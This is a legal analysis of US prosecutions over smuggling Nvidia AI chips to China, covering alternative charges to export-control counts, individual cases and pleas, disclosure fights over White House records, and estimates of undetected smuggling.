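Wire fraud is one of the four most common alternatives to an ECRA count. It has the same maximum sentence, but prosecutors can prove it without showing that anyone needed an export license.

| Charge | Maximum prison term per count | What prosecutors can avoid proving | What they must still prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling (18 U.S.C. 554) | 10 years | Willfulness; also the final destination, if the export broke some other law | The export was or would have been illegal, and the defendant acted fraudulently or knowingly |
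| Conspiracy to defraud the United States (18 U.S.C. 371) | 5 years | That the export needed a license or took place | An agreement to obstruct a government function by deceit, and a step toward carrying it out |
| False export filing (13 U.S.C. 305) | 5 years | That the export needed a license, or where the goods ended up | The filing was false or misleading, and the defendant knew it |
| Wire fraud (18 U.S.C. 1343) | 20 years | That anything was exported | A scheme to get money or property through lies that mattered, using an electronic communication across state or national borders |

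The smuggling statute covers goods sent out of the country "contrary to any law or regulation". If prosecutors rely on the chip rules as that law, they must still prove that the goods needed a license. But they can also rely on the requirement that exporters file accurate export information for goods worth $2,500 or more. If someone declares a crate of H100s as network adapters, prosecutors can argue that the shipment left illegally whether it stopped in Malaysia or went on to Shenzhen.

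The difference between "knowingly" and "willfully" is of limited help to prosecutors. The smuggling statute also punishes people who buy, hide or move goods before export, but only if they know that someone intends to export the goods illegally. A warehouse worker who thought the crates were going to Texas would have a defense to either charge.

False filing is the narrowest of the four offenses. Prosecutors need the form, evidence of the crate's true contents or recipient, and proof that the defendant knew the form was wrong. All of this evidence may be available in the United States. The charge is less useful against a supplier who never saw the form.

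In *Hammerschmidt v. United States* (1924), the Supreme Court said that conspiracy to defraud the United States includes interfering with lawful government functions by deceit, whether or not the government loses money. An agreement to mislead BIS inspectors can therefore qualify even if prosecutors cannot prove where the servers went. Lies told only to a private supplier are generally not enough, unless the conspirators meant to deceive the government through the supplier.

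Wire fraud is a better fit for lies told to a supplier. A buyer who falsely promises to keep servers in Thailand can commit fraud even if the seller receives the full price, because the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that prosecutors need not prove that the defendant intended to cause financial loss. They must still prove that the lie mattered to the seller.

Prosecutors can also combine these charges. In a Florida case filed in 2019, they charged Yang Yang and Ge Songtao over an attempt to send military-style boats and engines to China. One of the two counts in Yang's *Plea Agreement* with the Department of Justice was conspiracy under section 371, based partly on false export filings, and the maximum sentence for that count was five years. Ge agreed to plead guilty to the same two counts.

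### Hsu, Gong and Yuan

Alan Hao Hsu's plea in Operation Gatekeeper was the first conviction in an AI chip smuggling case, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). On October 10, 2025, Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and to what the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* calls "unlawful export activities". The second charge is almost certainly false export filing, because the official title of that offense is "Penalties for unlawful export information activities". Hsu's shipping papers described GPUs as adapter modules and adapter cards. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) calls the charge "unlawful export of information", which sounds like leaking technical data.

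The plea agreement covers more than 7,000 H100s and H200s that Hsu and others exported or tried to export, according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*. The smuggling statute covers both completed and attempted exports.

Weak proof of the destination probably doesn't explain this plea. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn complaint against another defendant, describes a Houston resident who is evidently Hsu. It states that shipping records show GPUs going through Singapore and Malaysia to China without the required licenses. Hsu and the company also received more than $50 million that originated in China, and they falsified paperwork to hide the destination. Prosecutors would still have had to convince a jury that Hsu acted willfully, but they seem to have had plenty of evidence.

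Another possible explanation, suggested by the timing, is that Hsu was helping investigators. The court kept his plea sealed until December 8, after agents had arrested Benlin Yuan on November 28 and Fanyue Gong on December 3. Hsu remained free on bond, and many of the records were still unavailable when the plea was unsealed. But prosecutors might also seal a plea just to avoid warning other suspects, and the public record does not show why Hsu faced no ECRA count.

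Hsu faces up to 10 years in prison, according to the Department of Justice. The company could receive probation and a fine of twice its gross gain. CyberScoop reports that Hsu, a naturalized citizen, was also warned that the plea could lead to loss of citizenship and deportation, so a smuggling conviction may have more serious consequences than its prison term suggests. Sentencing was set for February 18, 2026, but no sentence appears to have been made public by early December.

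Gong and Yuan allegedly worked with the same Hong Kong logistics company, yet prosecutors charged Gong with conspiring to smuggle goods and Yuan with conspiring to violate ECRA. The Justice Department lists a maximum sentence of 10 years for Gong and 20 for Yuan. Gong's maximum apparently comes from the smuggling statute, which the complaint cites along with section 371. A conspiracy count under section 371 alone would carry at most five years.

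The evidence against Yuan bears more directly on willfulness. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), another BIS agent's affidavit, describes what happened after agents detained GPUs from a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025. The intended recipient's associates, believing that an undercover agent had stolen the chips, offered $1 million for their release but wanted them inspected first. Yuan allegedly helped find the inspectors, agreed to make sure they did not say the goods were going to China, and discussed giving BIS a false story about the customer. If prosecutors prove this, jurors could readily infer that Yuan knew the export was restricted.

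Gong allegedly hired workers to "test and inspect" GPUs while actually having them replace Nvidia's labels. One worker told agents that Gong never explained the purpose, but the worker suspected that "it was not a good thing" and had seen videos saying such products could not be exported to China. This is good evidence of the worker's suspicions, but it does not show what Gong knew. A group chat that included people with Chinese phone numbers connects Gong to China more directly, but it is still weaker evidence than an agreement to lie to BIS.

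The smuggling charge also fits Gong's alleged job, since the statute covers people who conceal goods before an illegal export, and prosecutors may have chosen it for that reason. Neither complaint explains why the charges differ, and an indictment can add or replace charges. The higher maximum penalty does not show that Yuan had a larger part. Fox dates the conspiracy from November 2023 but Yuan's involvement only from May 21, 2025.

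### A year and a day in Los Angeles

On January 16, 2026, a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty in Los Angeles to a conspiracy charge over AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars" (Clough, 2026, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*). The defendant was very probably Chuan Geng or Shiwei Yang, the two people behind ALX Solutions. The court, nationality, region and value all match the Department of Justice's announcement of their arrests. The sentence of a year and a day followed on June 12, in a case that Clough describes in similar terms.

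Prosecutors originally charged Geng and Yang with violating ECRA. The exact conspiracy count in the plea remains uncertain. Conspiracy under ECRA itself carries up to 20 years in prison, but prosecutors can instead charge an agreement to violate ECRA under section 371, the general conspiracy statute, which carries up to five. A headline about "conspiring to unlawfully export" chips could describe either charge.

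Charging a conspiracy to violate ECRA under section 371 lowers the sentence but does not make the case easier to prove. In *United States v. Feola* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a conspiracy conviction requires at least the state of mind that the planned crime requires. A defendant who pleads guilty to this charge therefore still admits willfulness. Prosecutors avoid having to prove willfulness only when they use section 371's other branch, conspiracy to defraud the United States.

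Maximums are also a poor guide to actual sentences. Judges must consult the federal Sentencing Guidelines, though they may depart from them. Export offenses that evade national security controls normally start at level 26, or 63 to 78 months for a defendant without a criminal record. Other export offenses start at level 14, or 15 to 21 months. A guilty plea lowers either level. Because smuggling can fall under the same guideline as an ECRA violation, switching the charge from ECRA to smuggling may barely change the recommended range, but a five-year maximum would rule out the top of that range.

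Defense lawyers can argue for the lower starting point at sentencing because, according to O'Neill, BIS formally controls H100s and H200s for "regional stability" and "anti-terrorism" reasons. Prosecutors can reply that BIS stated a national security purpose when it adopted the chip rules. This dispute could affect a sentence more than whether the maximum is 10 or 20 years. It is unclear whether the dispute affected the Los Angeles sentence.

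The extra day in a sentence of a year and a day is probably deliberate, because federal prisoners can earn time off for good conduct only if their sentence is longer than a year. With that time off, the sentence can end after about ten months. A sentence that short could reflect weak evidence, cooperation with investigators, a small role or the judge's view of the defendant.

### Two cases in which the proof fell short

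Outsiders usually cannot tell how a jury would have decided a case that ended in a plea. Jin Guanghua's case is an exception because two juries heard it before the plea. Prosecutors accused Jin, a Chinese national, of helping North Korea evade sanctions through tobacco smuggling. The docket for *USA v. HYON-SOP et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) shows that the first jury deadlocked on all seven counts in October 2025. In April 2026, the second jury acquitted Jin of conspiracy to commit bank fraud and deadlocked on the other six counts.

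Prosecutors could have tried those six counts again, and the judge calculated that a third trial would have to begin by July 15. Instead, on June 4, Jin pleaded guilty to a new charge, conspiracy to defraud the United States (Bantz, 2026, *North Korea Sanctions Case Ends In Plea After 2 Mistrials*). The judge sentenced Jin that day to 48 months, with credit for time already served. The maximum was 60 months, so the lesser count did not produce an especially light sentence.

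The sequence fits the theory that prosecutors turn to a different charge when they fail to prove the original one. It is unclear what the jurors doubted, because a deadlocked jury gives no reasons and its members may have had different doubts. Jin's case also did not involve chips or ECRA. But after two trials without a conviction, both sides understood the risks much better than they could have before the first.

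Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, took confidential files about the company's AI infrastructure. In January 2026, a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended to benefit China's government (Miller, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*). Chhabria called it a "rare criminal trial" in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence of one element of the crime.

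Ding's theft convictions stood because theft does not require a connection to a foreign state. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that his alleged connections were to Chinese technology companies. Each espionage count carried up to 15 years in prison, and each theft count up to 10.

ECRA does not require intent to benefit a foreign government. An exporter who willfully sends H100s to a private company in Shenzhen without a license commits the offense even if the only motive is profit. Ding's case therefore does not suggest that ECRA prosecutions will fail for the same reason. It is more useful as an example of charging two offenses for the same conduct. If a chip dealer is charged with both an ECRA violation and smuggling based on false papers, a judge who finds too little evidence of willfulness may still uphold the smuggling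 conviction.

### A plea calculation

A defendant can compare a plea offer with the expected sentence at trial, which is found by multiplying each possible sentence by its probability and adding the results.

A dealer faces one ECRA count and one smuggling count. Lawyers on both sides expect 70 months in prison if a jury convicts on the ECRA count and 40 if it convicts only on smuggling. A guilty plea to the ECRA count would bring 50 months, and a plea to smuggling would bring 30.

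| State of the evidence | Chance of ECRA conviction | Chance of smuggling conviction only | Chance of acquittal | Average result of a trial | Pleas that beat a trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong on everything | 90% | 5% | 5% | 65 months | ECRA or smuggling |
| Weak on willfulness | 30% | 50% | 20% | 41 months | Smuggling only |
| Weak on both counts | 10% | 30% | 60% | 19 months | Neither |

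With weak evidence of willfulness, the average sentence at trial is 30% of 70 months plus 50% of 40 months, or 41 months. The dealer would reject 50 months for an ECRA plea but accept 30 for smuggling. Prosecutors also have a reason to agree, since a trial would give them only a 30% chance of an ECRA conviction and a 20% chance of no conviction. They can insist on the ECRA plea when the evidence is strong. If it is weak on both counts, the dealer does better at trial, and prosecutors may drop the case.

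Real plea decisions don't depend only on the expected sentence. Many defendants would accept 45 months to avoid even a small chance of 70, while others would take a bad gamble at trial for a chance to avoid deportation. Prosecutors and defendants may also disagree about the odds of conviction, especially while a request for foreign evidence is pending.

Prosecutors may also accept a lesser plea in exchange for testimony. Suppose the dealer's testimony would raise the chance of convicting the scheme's organizer from 40% to 70%, and the organizer would receive 120 months if convicted. The testimony would add an average of 36 months to the organizer's punishment. Even with strong evidence against the dealer, prosecutors might accept the 30-month smuggling plea instead of insisting on 50 months, because the 20 months they would give up is less than that gain. The public would see the same smuggling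 plea as in a case with weak proof of willfulness.

### Minor roles and rewards for testimony

Prosecutors may therefore accept a lesser count from someone they could have convicted of more, sometimes because that person played a minor role. Yi-Chi Shih, a California engineer, obtained specialized microwave chips for a Chinese company through a scheme that deceived their manufacturer. An associate, Kiet Mai, pleaded guilty to one smuggling count and received 18 months' probation and a $5,000 fine, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Shih went to trial, lost and received 63 months in prison. Mai's smuggling count and light sentence plausibly reflect a smaller part in the scheme, although Mai may also have offered help that the public record does not mention.

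A smuggling charge can involve a large scheme or a defendant with a major role. In October 2026, agents arrested the owner of a technology company in California's San Gabriel Valley on a three-count indictment. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) describes the alleged offense as smuggling servers to China.

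Another reason to offer a lower charge is to get testimony. A Justice Department plea agreement from the Middle District of Florida, where prosecutors brought the Tampa chip case, requires the defendant to cooperate fully against other people, testify truthfully and hand over relevant documents. Prosecutors can then ask the judge for a lower sentence if the help was substantial, but they can do so without reducing the charge. Ting-Wei Sun agreed to testify in the Super Micro case if asked and still admitted conspiring to violate export controls. A jury may also find a witness who has admitted the main crime more believable.

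Some defendants plead guilty to charges with a lower maximum sentence despite strong evidence that they knew the rules. The Department of Justice announced that Kirakosyan, whom Germany had extradited in August 2025, pleaded guilty to one conspiracy count with a five-year maximum. Prosecutors say he knew that certain shipments to Russia were prohibited without a license, so weak proof of knowledge probably doesn't explain the lower charge. The extradition may have limited the available charges, or prosecutors may have accepted a lower maximum to avoid a trial. Chistyakov, a Latvian broker who conspired to export aircraft technology to Russia, also faced a five-year maximum after pleading guilty.

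Prosecutors sometimes insist on the main export charge even when lesser ones are available. A grand jury indicted Lin Chen in 2020 for conspiracy, false export filings, smuggling and violations of the sanctions statute that predates ECRA. Chen had arranged to send a machine for processing silicon wafers to a restricted Chinese company under another company's name. The Department of Justice says Chen knew that the buyer could not receive such goods without a license. Chen pleaded guilty to causing an illegal export, the charge that required willfulness, rather than to smuggling or a false filing.

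Justice Department policy gives some support to the explanation that prosecutors accept lesser counts because their proof is weak. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to pursue the most serious offense they could readily prove, with exceptions for unusual facts. A plea to a lesser count could then mean that prosecutors doubted they could prove the ECRA violation. But seriousness under the policy depends largely on the recommended sentence, which can be the same for smuggling and ECRA violations. A prosecutor could therefore choose the smuggling count without treating it as a concession.

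## How changes in US chip policy complicate a trial

Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty in Operation Gatekeeper, but Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan pleaded not guilty. While prosecutors were preparing to try them in Houston over a plan to smuggle chips to China, the government complicated the case by relaxing its policy on some of the same chips.

### The dispute over White House records

The Justice Department announced the charges on December 8, 2025. In the announcement, the US attorney in Houston said, "The country that controls these chips will control AI technology." Hours later, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell H200s to vetted customers in China and that the United States would take 25% of the revenue. He wrote that the Commerce Department was still "finalizing the details," according to CyberScoop. The rule that followed in January 2026 made licenses easier to get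 but still required them.

Only some of the chips in the case are H200s, the model Trump named in his announcement. The Wire China describes a $55.6 million order that Hsu placed in January 2025 for circuit boards holding 1,600 H200s and 800 H100s.

Lawyers for one of the two defendants argued that more information about Trump's dealings with Nvidia and China might help prove their client's innocence. In early June 2026, Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to give the defense nonpublic presidential materials on the relaxed policy. He had indicated that he would dismiss the case if they refused. Bloomberg Tax reported that the Justice Department asked him to reconsider, arguing that the communications were privileged.

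The trial was due to begin on June 15. Late that day, Hoyt postponed it without setting a new date and withdrew his demand for White House records, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). He accepted, in the final paragraph of the postponement order, that prosecutors had met their disclosure duties without those records.

News coverage through early December does not appear to mention a later trial date, a plea or a verdict, although the court may have taken steps that went unreported. EconoTimes reported on December 1 that a judge in one of five chip cases had excluded key evidence. It did not name the case, so the ruling may not concern the Houston case.

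### What prosecutors must disclose

Federal prosecutors have two main disclosure duties. The constitutional one comes from *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), in which the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must give the defense favorable evidence that is material to guilt or punishment. The Court later held that evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result.

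The other duty comes from Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which requires prosecutors to share, if the defense asks, documents in the government's possession that are material to preparing the defense. The defense can meet this standard more easily than the *Brady* standard, because a document can help a lawyer prepare without being likely to change the verdict. But in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Court limited this part of Rule 16 to material that helps answer the prosecution's case, so Gong and Yuan could not use it to look for proof that the government had charged them for political reasons.

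Unpublished White House records would probably do little to answer the charges. The defendants could not have relied on a memo they never saw, and a private discussion could not cancel a published license requirement. But if officials had admitted in early 2025 that exporters could not tell whether H200 sales to China needed a license, the defense could use the admission to show that a claim of confusion was believable. An internal finding that the sales posed little danger might also support a shorter sentence, and the *Brady* disclosure rule covers evidence about punishment as well as guilt.

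A claim of privilege might not have ended the dispute. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court recognized a privilege for presidential communications but ordered President Nixon to surrender tapes because the prosecutor had shown a specific need for them in a criminal trial. Hoyt's order was much less specific, requiring prosecutors to examine "any and all statements published or unpublished" for policies that affected enforcement of the relevant laws, even tangentially.

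The threat to dismiss the case also had a legal basis. In *Jencks v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court held that if the government refuses to produce evidence the defendant is entitled to, it must drop the prosecution. Rule 16 also lets judges take milder steps, such as postponing the trial or excluding evidence. The Justice Department could have appealed a dismissal, but the appeal might have taken a year or more.

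### Who belongs to the prosecution team

Prosecutors cannot avoid these duties by leaving favorable evidence in another agency's files. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the Supreme Court held that they must find out what the police and others acting on the government's behalf in the case know. Lawyers call this group the prosecution team. In the Houston case, it plainly includes the BIS, Homeland Security Investigations and FBI agents who investigated. It is less certain whether it includes BIS officials who only write policy.

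To decide whether an agency is part of the prosecution team, courts look at whether its staff took part in the investigation or worked closely with prosecutors. Belonging to the same government is not usually enough. In *United States v. Libby* (2006), a trial judge in Washington applied Rule 16 to records held by the vice president's office, which had given investigators many documents. White House records can therefore be subject to disclosure, but the ruling depended on the office's role in that investigation.

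The defense had based its argument on Trump's unusually close control of the Justice Department, but Hoyt's reasoning went much further. He wrote of the president and the department that "together they represent the arm or branch of the government that prosecutes". On that view, any president would be part of the prosecution team in every federal case, and a defendant charged with tax evasion could ask for the president's private discussions of tax policy.

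Defendants in other cases could also make that narrower argument. Liz Cannon, who once supervised export prosecutions at the Justice Department, told Bloomberg Tax that the ruling was not entirely surprising because the administration had so publicly directed the department's work. The argument would be strongest if defendants could show that the White House had intervened in their prosecution, for example by discussing whether to charge someone.

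### The rule on the day of the export

A later change in policy does not excuse an earlier crime. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), the Supreme Court held that lifting a ban on arms sales did not prevent prosecution for an earlier conspiracy to violate it. President Roosevelt had banned arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay in 1934, then lifted the ban in November 1935. About two months later, a grand jury indicted the company for conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia while the ban was in force. The Court applied the same reasoning to a wartime price regulation in *United States v. Hark* (1944).

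Courts once ended pending prosecutions when the legislature repealed the underlying criminal statute, but Congress largely abolished that practice in 1871. In any case, Congress has not repealed ECRA.

The Houston defendants would gain little even if the January 2026 policy covered 2025, because they are accused of helping people who disguised the goods and never applied for a license.

The date matters more to an exporter's state of mind. The table compares three exports of H200s to China, none of them licensed.

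| Date of export | Policy at the time | What the exporter might argue | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | License required, and BIS presumed denial | The government later decided that such sales were acceptable | Very weak, because the exporter could not have relied on a decision that nobody had made |
| December 20, 2025 | The same rule, but Trump had announced that sales would be allowed | The exporter thought the announcement had already taken effect | Plausible if the exporter shipped openly to a customer who seemed eligible |
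| February 2026 | License required, with case-by-case review | BIS would have approved the sale | Weak, because a willful exporter must still get the license first |

The December exporter could also claim entrapment by estoppel, a defense that protects people who reasonably rely on an official's assurance that their conduct is legal. But the exporter would have to explain why a post about vetted customers and unfinished details seemed to permit an immediate sale. Jurors would probably not believe this explanation if the exporter had relabeled the chips as adapters.

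### What the defense can still gain

In Houston, prosecutors date Hsu's exports from October 2024 to May 2025, long before Trump's announcement. Policy toward China was getting stricter in spring 2025, when the government restricted Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed for the Chinese market. The defense's best argument about confusion may rest on BIS's announcement in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Yuan allegedly became involved later that month and could claim to have thought the restrictions were being lifted generally. But BIS had not dropped the older license requirement for China, and Yuan allegedly agreed to keep inspectors from mentioning China.

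Gong has a similar difficulty. According to The Wire China, investigators found five shipments that workers had relabeled under Gong's supervision and that were then sent to Canada as "adapters". These chips did not need a license for Canada, so an honest exporter shipping to a Canadian customer would have had no export-control reason to hide the brand. Gong could still deny knowing where the chips would go next, but that defense would be just as strong if US policy had never changed.

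The policy change may help the defense more with jurors' sympathies. A juror may wonder why two men should go to prison over chips whose sale the president has since approved, especially when the government takes a quarter of the money. Lawmakers drew a similar contrast in a letter posted by the Office of Rep. Amo, noting that Trump had approved the sales "mere hours after" the Justice Department called the chips a security threat.

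Judges tell jurors to follow the law even if they disagree with it, and can exclude evidence that would mainly invite sympathy. But jurors do not have to explain an acquittal, and prosecutors cannot appeal one. A single determined juror can also prevent a conviction.

The dispute has already delayed the trial. Delay can help defendants if witnesses forget details or prosecutors lose interest, but it also gives prosecutors more time to get foreign records or persuade another participant to testify. For any defendant still in jail, each postponement is also partly a punishment before any verdict. Gong and Yuan were in custody when the Justice Department announced the charges.

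If a jury convicts, the defense can argue on appeal that Hoyt should have kept the original order. To win under *Brady*, it would have to show that the missing records were favorable and could have changed the result, which is hard for lawyers who have never seen them. An appeals court could ask the trial judge to inspect specific documents privately, but it probably wouldn't without some reason to think they were useful.

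The relaxed policy may help the defense most at sentencing. A judge who cannot excuse the offense can still consider how serious it was, and the defense could point out that the government now permits some H200 sales. Prosecutors would answer that officials have vetted the permitted buyers.

### How prosecutors can answer

Cannon suggests that prosecutors call a Commerce Department licensing officer to explain that the president's comments did not change policy at the time of the exports. Prosecutors would probably call such an officer anyway, to prove that the exports needed a license and had none.

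Prosecutors would have to choose the witness carefully. After the officer testifies, the Jencks Act entitles the defense to any earlier statements by the officer that the government holds on the same subject. If the officer had also helped write the H200 policy, those statements might include the policy discussions that they are trying to keep out of the trial. An officer who handles only classifications and license records would be a safer choice.

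Prosecutors can also ask the judge to exclude evidence of the later policy and to instruct jurors to apply the rule in force at the time of the export. They are more likely to succeed if they focus on false labels and missing licenses and do not raise military superiority themselves. ECRA does not require proof that a particular shipment harmed national security. If prosecutors tell jurors that these chips are too dangerous for China to have, the defense can reasonably ask to present evidence that the president approved sales of the H200.

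The two policies can also be reconciled. Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council staffer, told CyberScoop that the department must prosecute violations of the laws "as they existed". She added that even supporters of legal sales should want to stop smugglers, because smuggled chips end up in unknown uses. A government that allows sales only to vetted customers has a reason to punish people who avoid the vetting.

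### Classified evidence

Prosecutors in chip cases may face a different disclosure problem if intelligence agencies help identify a buyer. An intercepted message might show that servers reached a military laboratory in China, but using it in court could reveal how the United States obtained it. The reported dispute in Houston concerned privilege, and no public account seems to describe a dispute over classified evidence in a chip case.

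The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 governs how courts handle classified information in criminal cases. Before trial, the judge can let prosecutors give the defense a summary in place of a classified document. A defendant who wants to use classified information must give notice, and the judge then holds a hearing on whether it is relevant and admissible. Prosecutors can propose a substitute, such as a written admission of the fact the document would prove, if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to make a defense.

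If no substitute is good enough and the attorney general still refuses disclosure, the judge can dismiss the charges or choose a narrower response, such as dropping one count or ruling against the government on one issue. Prosecutors therefore have good reason to build a chip case from shipping papers and seized phones. They do not have to prove that the buyer was military, so they may be able to leave the intercepted message out. But if anything in the message helps the defendant, they must deal with it even if they never planned to use it.

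### Whether prosecutions could be traded away

The H200 policy was part of wider negotiations with Beijing, so the administration might drop a prosecution to win trade concessions. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, warned against this in CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026). He did not identify a chip case in which the administration had done so.

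The closest recent example is a worm-smuggling case in which prosecutors charged three Chinese researchers at the University of Michigan over biological materials that a colleague sent from China. On February 5, 2026, a judge dismissed the charges at the Justice Department's request, and the three went home. Michigan Public's *3 UM scientists were charged in worm smuggling scheme* (2026) quotes defense lawyers who credited the Chinese consulate in Chicago. One said he had received a call about "serious talks" between the two governments.

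These accounts are secondhand, and the US attorney's office would not comment on China's role. The case also had weaknesses, because the materials were mostly harmless worms, one defense lawyer was already working toward a misdemeanor plea, and another planned to challenge an interview held without a translator. Burnham, in FDD's *U.S. Prosecution of Chinese Scientists May Have Been Abandoned* (2026), calls the evidence of the defendants' alleged military links strong and the dismissal a potentially dangerous precedent. Even if the consulate did influence the outcome, the government would give up far less by dropping a minor case against three researchers than by dropping a $160 million chip case.

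The dismissal of the Pangang trade-secrets case is harder to interpret. Prosecutors dropped the charges six days after the trial began on July 7, 2026, and cannot refile them, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026). They gave no reason. Diplomacy may explain the decision, since the Chinese state owns Pangang, but more ordinary explanations are also possible.

Prosecutors had disclosed FBI interview notes late, after telling the defense that none existed. David Ryan, a lawyer quoted in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ’s Midtrial Dismissal* (2026), called this a significant error but cautioned against assuming it caused the dismissal. He saw no sign of a broader change in enforcement priorities. In Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in Daily Journal on DOJ’s Midtrial Dismissal* (2026), Ryan also mentioned fading memories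 and prosecutors' ethical duty to drop a case they no longer believe they can prove.

There is better evidence that the administration has held back regulations and sanctions. Firstpost's *US halts plans to sanction China's spy agency* (2025) reports that, to protect trade talks, the administration halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security. After a trade truce in October 2025, officials told Commerce staff who police foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia", according to sources cited in The Standard's *Trump pauses China tech bans ahead of Xi summit*. Both decisions show a willingness to give up some enforcement for diplomatic reasons, though neither ended a criminal case.

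There appears to be no public evidence that this has happened in a chip prosecution, and several cases went ahead at awkward moments. Prosecutors announced the Georgia charges on the same day that Trump gave new dates for the Beijing summit, according to The Star's *Chinese nationals, companies charged in US with smuggling AI chips* (2026). In November, the Commerce Department announced its new license requirements the day before Trump was due in Shenzhen to meet Xi, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Prosecutors won the Huawei verdict later that month, and the Super Micro indictment that named Shuwei Shao followed on December 8.

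These cases make a general halt to prosecutions unlikely, but the government could still quietly drop or soften a particular case. Rule 48 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure requires a judge's permission to dismiss an indictment, and judges rarely refuse when the defendant agrees. Prosecutors may give only a brief reason or, as in the Pangang case, none. If the White House offered to drop charges against one chip defendant, lawyers for the others could cite the offer as evidence that the president was part of the prosecution team and ask again for the records that Hoyt denied them.

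## Why many schemes bring no charges, and what the record leaves out

Prosecutors can drop a chip case quietly, and many alleged smuggling schemes never reach a US court. The most useful public list is Epoch AI's April 2026 table of twelve alleged diversions. It draws on indictments and news reports about 2024 and 2025, and leaves out attempts that had clearly failed.

| Alleged scheme | Chips | US charges by April 2026 | Position on December 8, 2026 |
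|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 80,000 | Yes | One guilty plea |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | No | Named in the Super Micro indictment but not charged |
| Aperia | 10,000 | No | Singapore is prosecuting |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | No | Singapore is prosecuting |
| "Mike", a broker | 4,800 | No | No known charges |
| "William", a broker | 2,400 | No | No known charges |
| Leslie Zhou | 2,000 | No | No known charges |
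| Hao Global | 1,776 | Yes | Two guilty pleas, one by the company |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | Yes | Very probably one guilty plea |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | Yes | One guilty plea |
| A merchant in Shenzhen | 60 | No | No known charges |
| A college student | 6 | No | No known charges |

By April 2026, US prosecutors had brought charges over four of the twelve schemes. Those four account for about 84,000 of roughly 157,000 chips, or 53%. But 80,000 of the 84,000 are in the Super Micro case. The other three schemes account for about 3,800 of the remaining 77,000 chips, or 5%.

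The 5% share depends on which chips one counts. For Hao Global, Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips that apparently reached China, although the plea agreement covers more than 7,000 that Hsu and others exported or tried to export. Counting all of those would raise the share to 11%.

An arrest in October 2026 added a scheme that was not in the table. Prosecutors allege that Greg Lui, the owner of the California company EarthMade Computer, smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers to China in 2023 and 2024. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that one order of 27 servers cost about $7.6 million. If the other servers cost the same and each held eight GPUs, $300 million would buy about 8,500 GPUs, more than five times the number in the ALX case. Adding them to Epoch AI's figures raises the share outside the Super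 Micro case from 5% to 14%.

Megaspeed could change the result much more. The December 8 indictment appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked the company to chip smuggling, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). If all 50,000 of Megaspeed's missing GPUs counted as charged, the share would rise to 73%.

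That would be too generous, and the 14% is easier to defend. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, and the public allegations concern servers that Shuwei Shao ordered for it and its customers, not the gap in its inventory. Even the order for more than 1,000 servers would contain only about 8,000 GPUs, at eight per server. Epoch AI also noted in April that Megaspeed reportedly bought from Nvidia and another server maker, so the servers in the indictment may not be among the missing ones.

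### How much smuggling nobody has reported

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. By this measure, the 400 A100s in the Tampa case count as 126 H100s. The median estimate would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

The estimate combines two models. Epoch AI runs each one many times with different random values for the uncertain numbers, a method called Monte Carlo simulation.

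In the first model, Epoch AI takes the alleged diversions, reduces them to allow for false reports and chips that never arrived, and divides the result by the share of smuggling it thinks has come to light. If 150,000 H100-equivalents remained after the reductions, a share of 25% would imply a true total of 600,000. A share of 10% would imply 1.5 million, and 60% would imply 250,000.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for AI chips. Epoch AI assumes a median of about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It gives the 90% range as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote. The 660,000 estimate is not evidence that most smuggling goes undetected, because Epoch AI assumed something close to that to calculate it.

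The second model starts with sellers in China and does not need a detection rate. Epoch AI multiplies its estimates of the number of vendors in 2024 (38 to 150) and the number of chips each one sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for chips that buyers import without a vendor. The median is about 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first model. This gives the overall estimate some support, but many of the inputs come from what traders told reporters, and traders may exaggerate.

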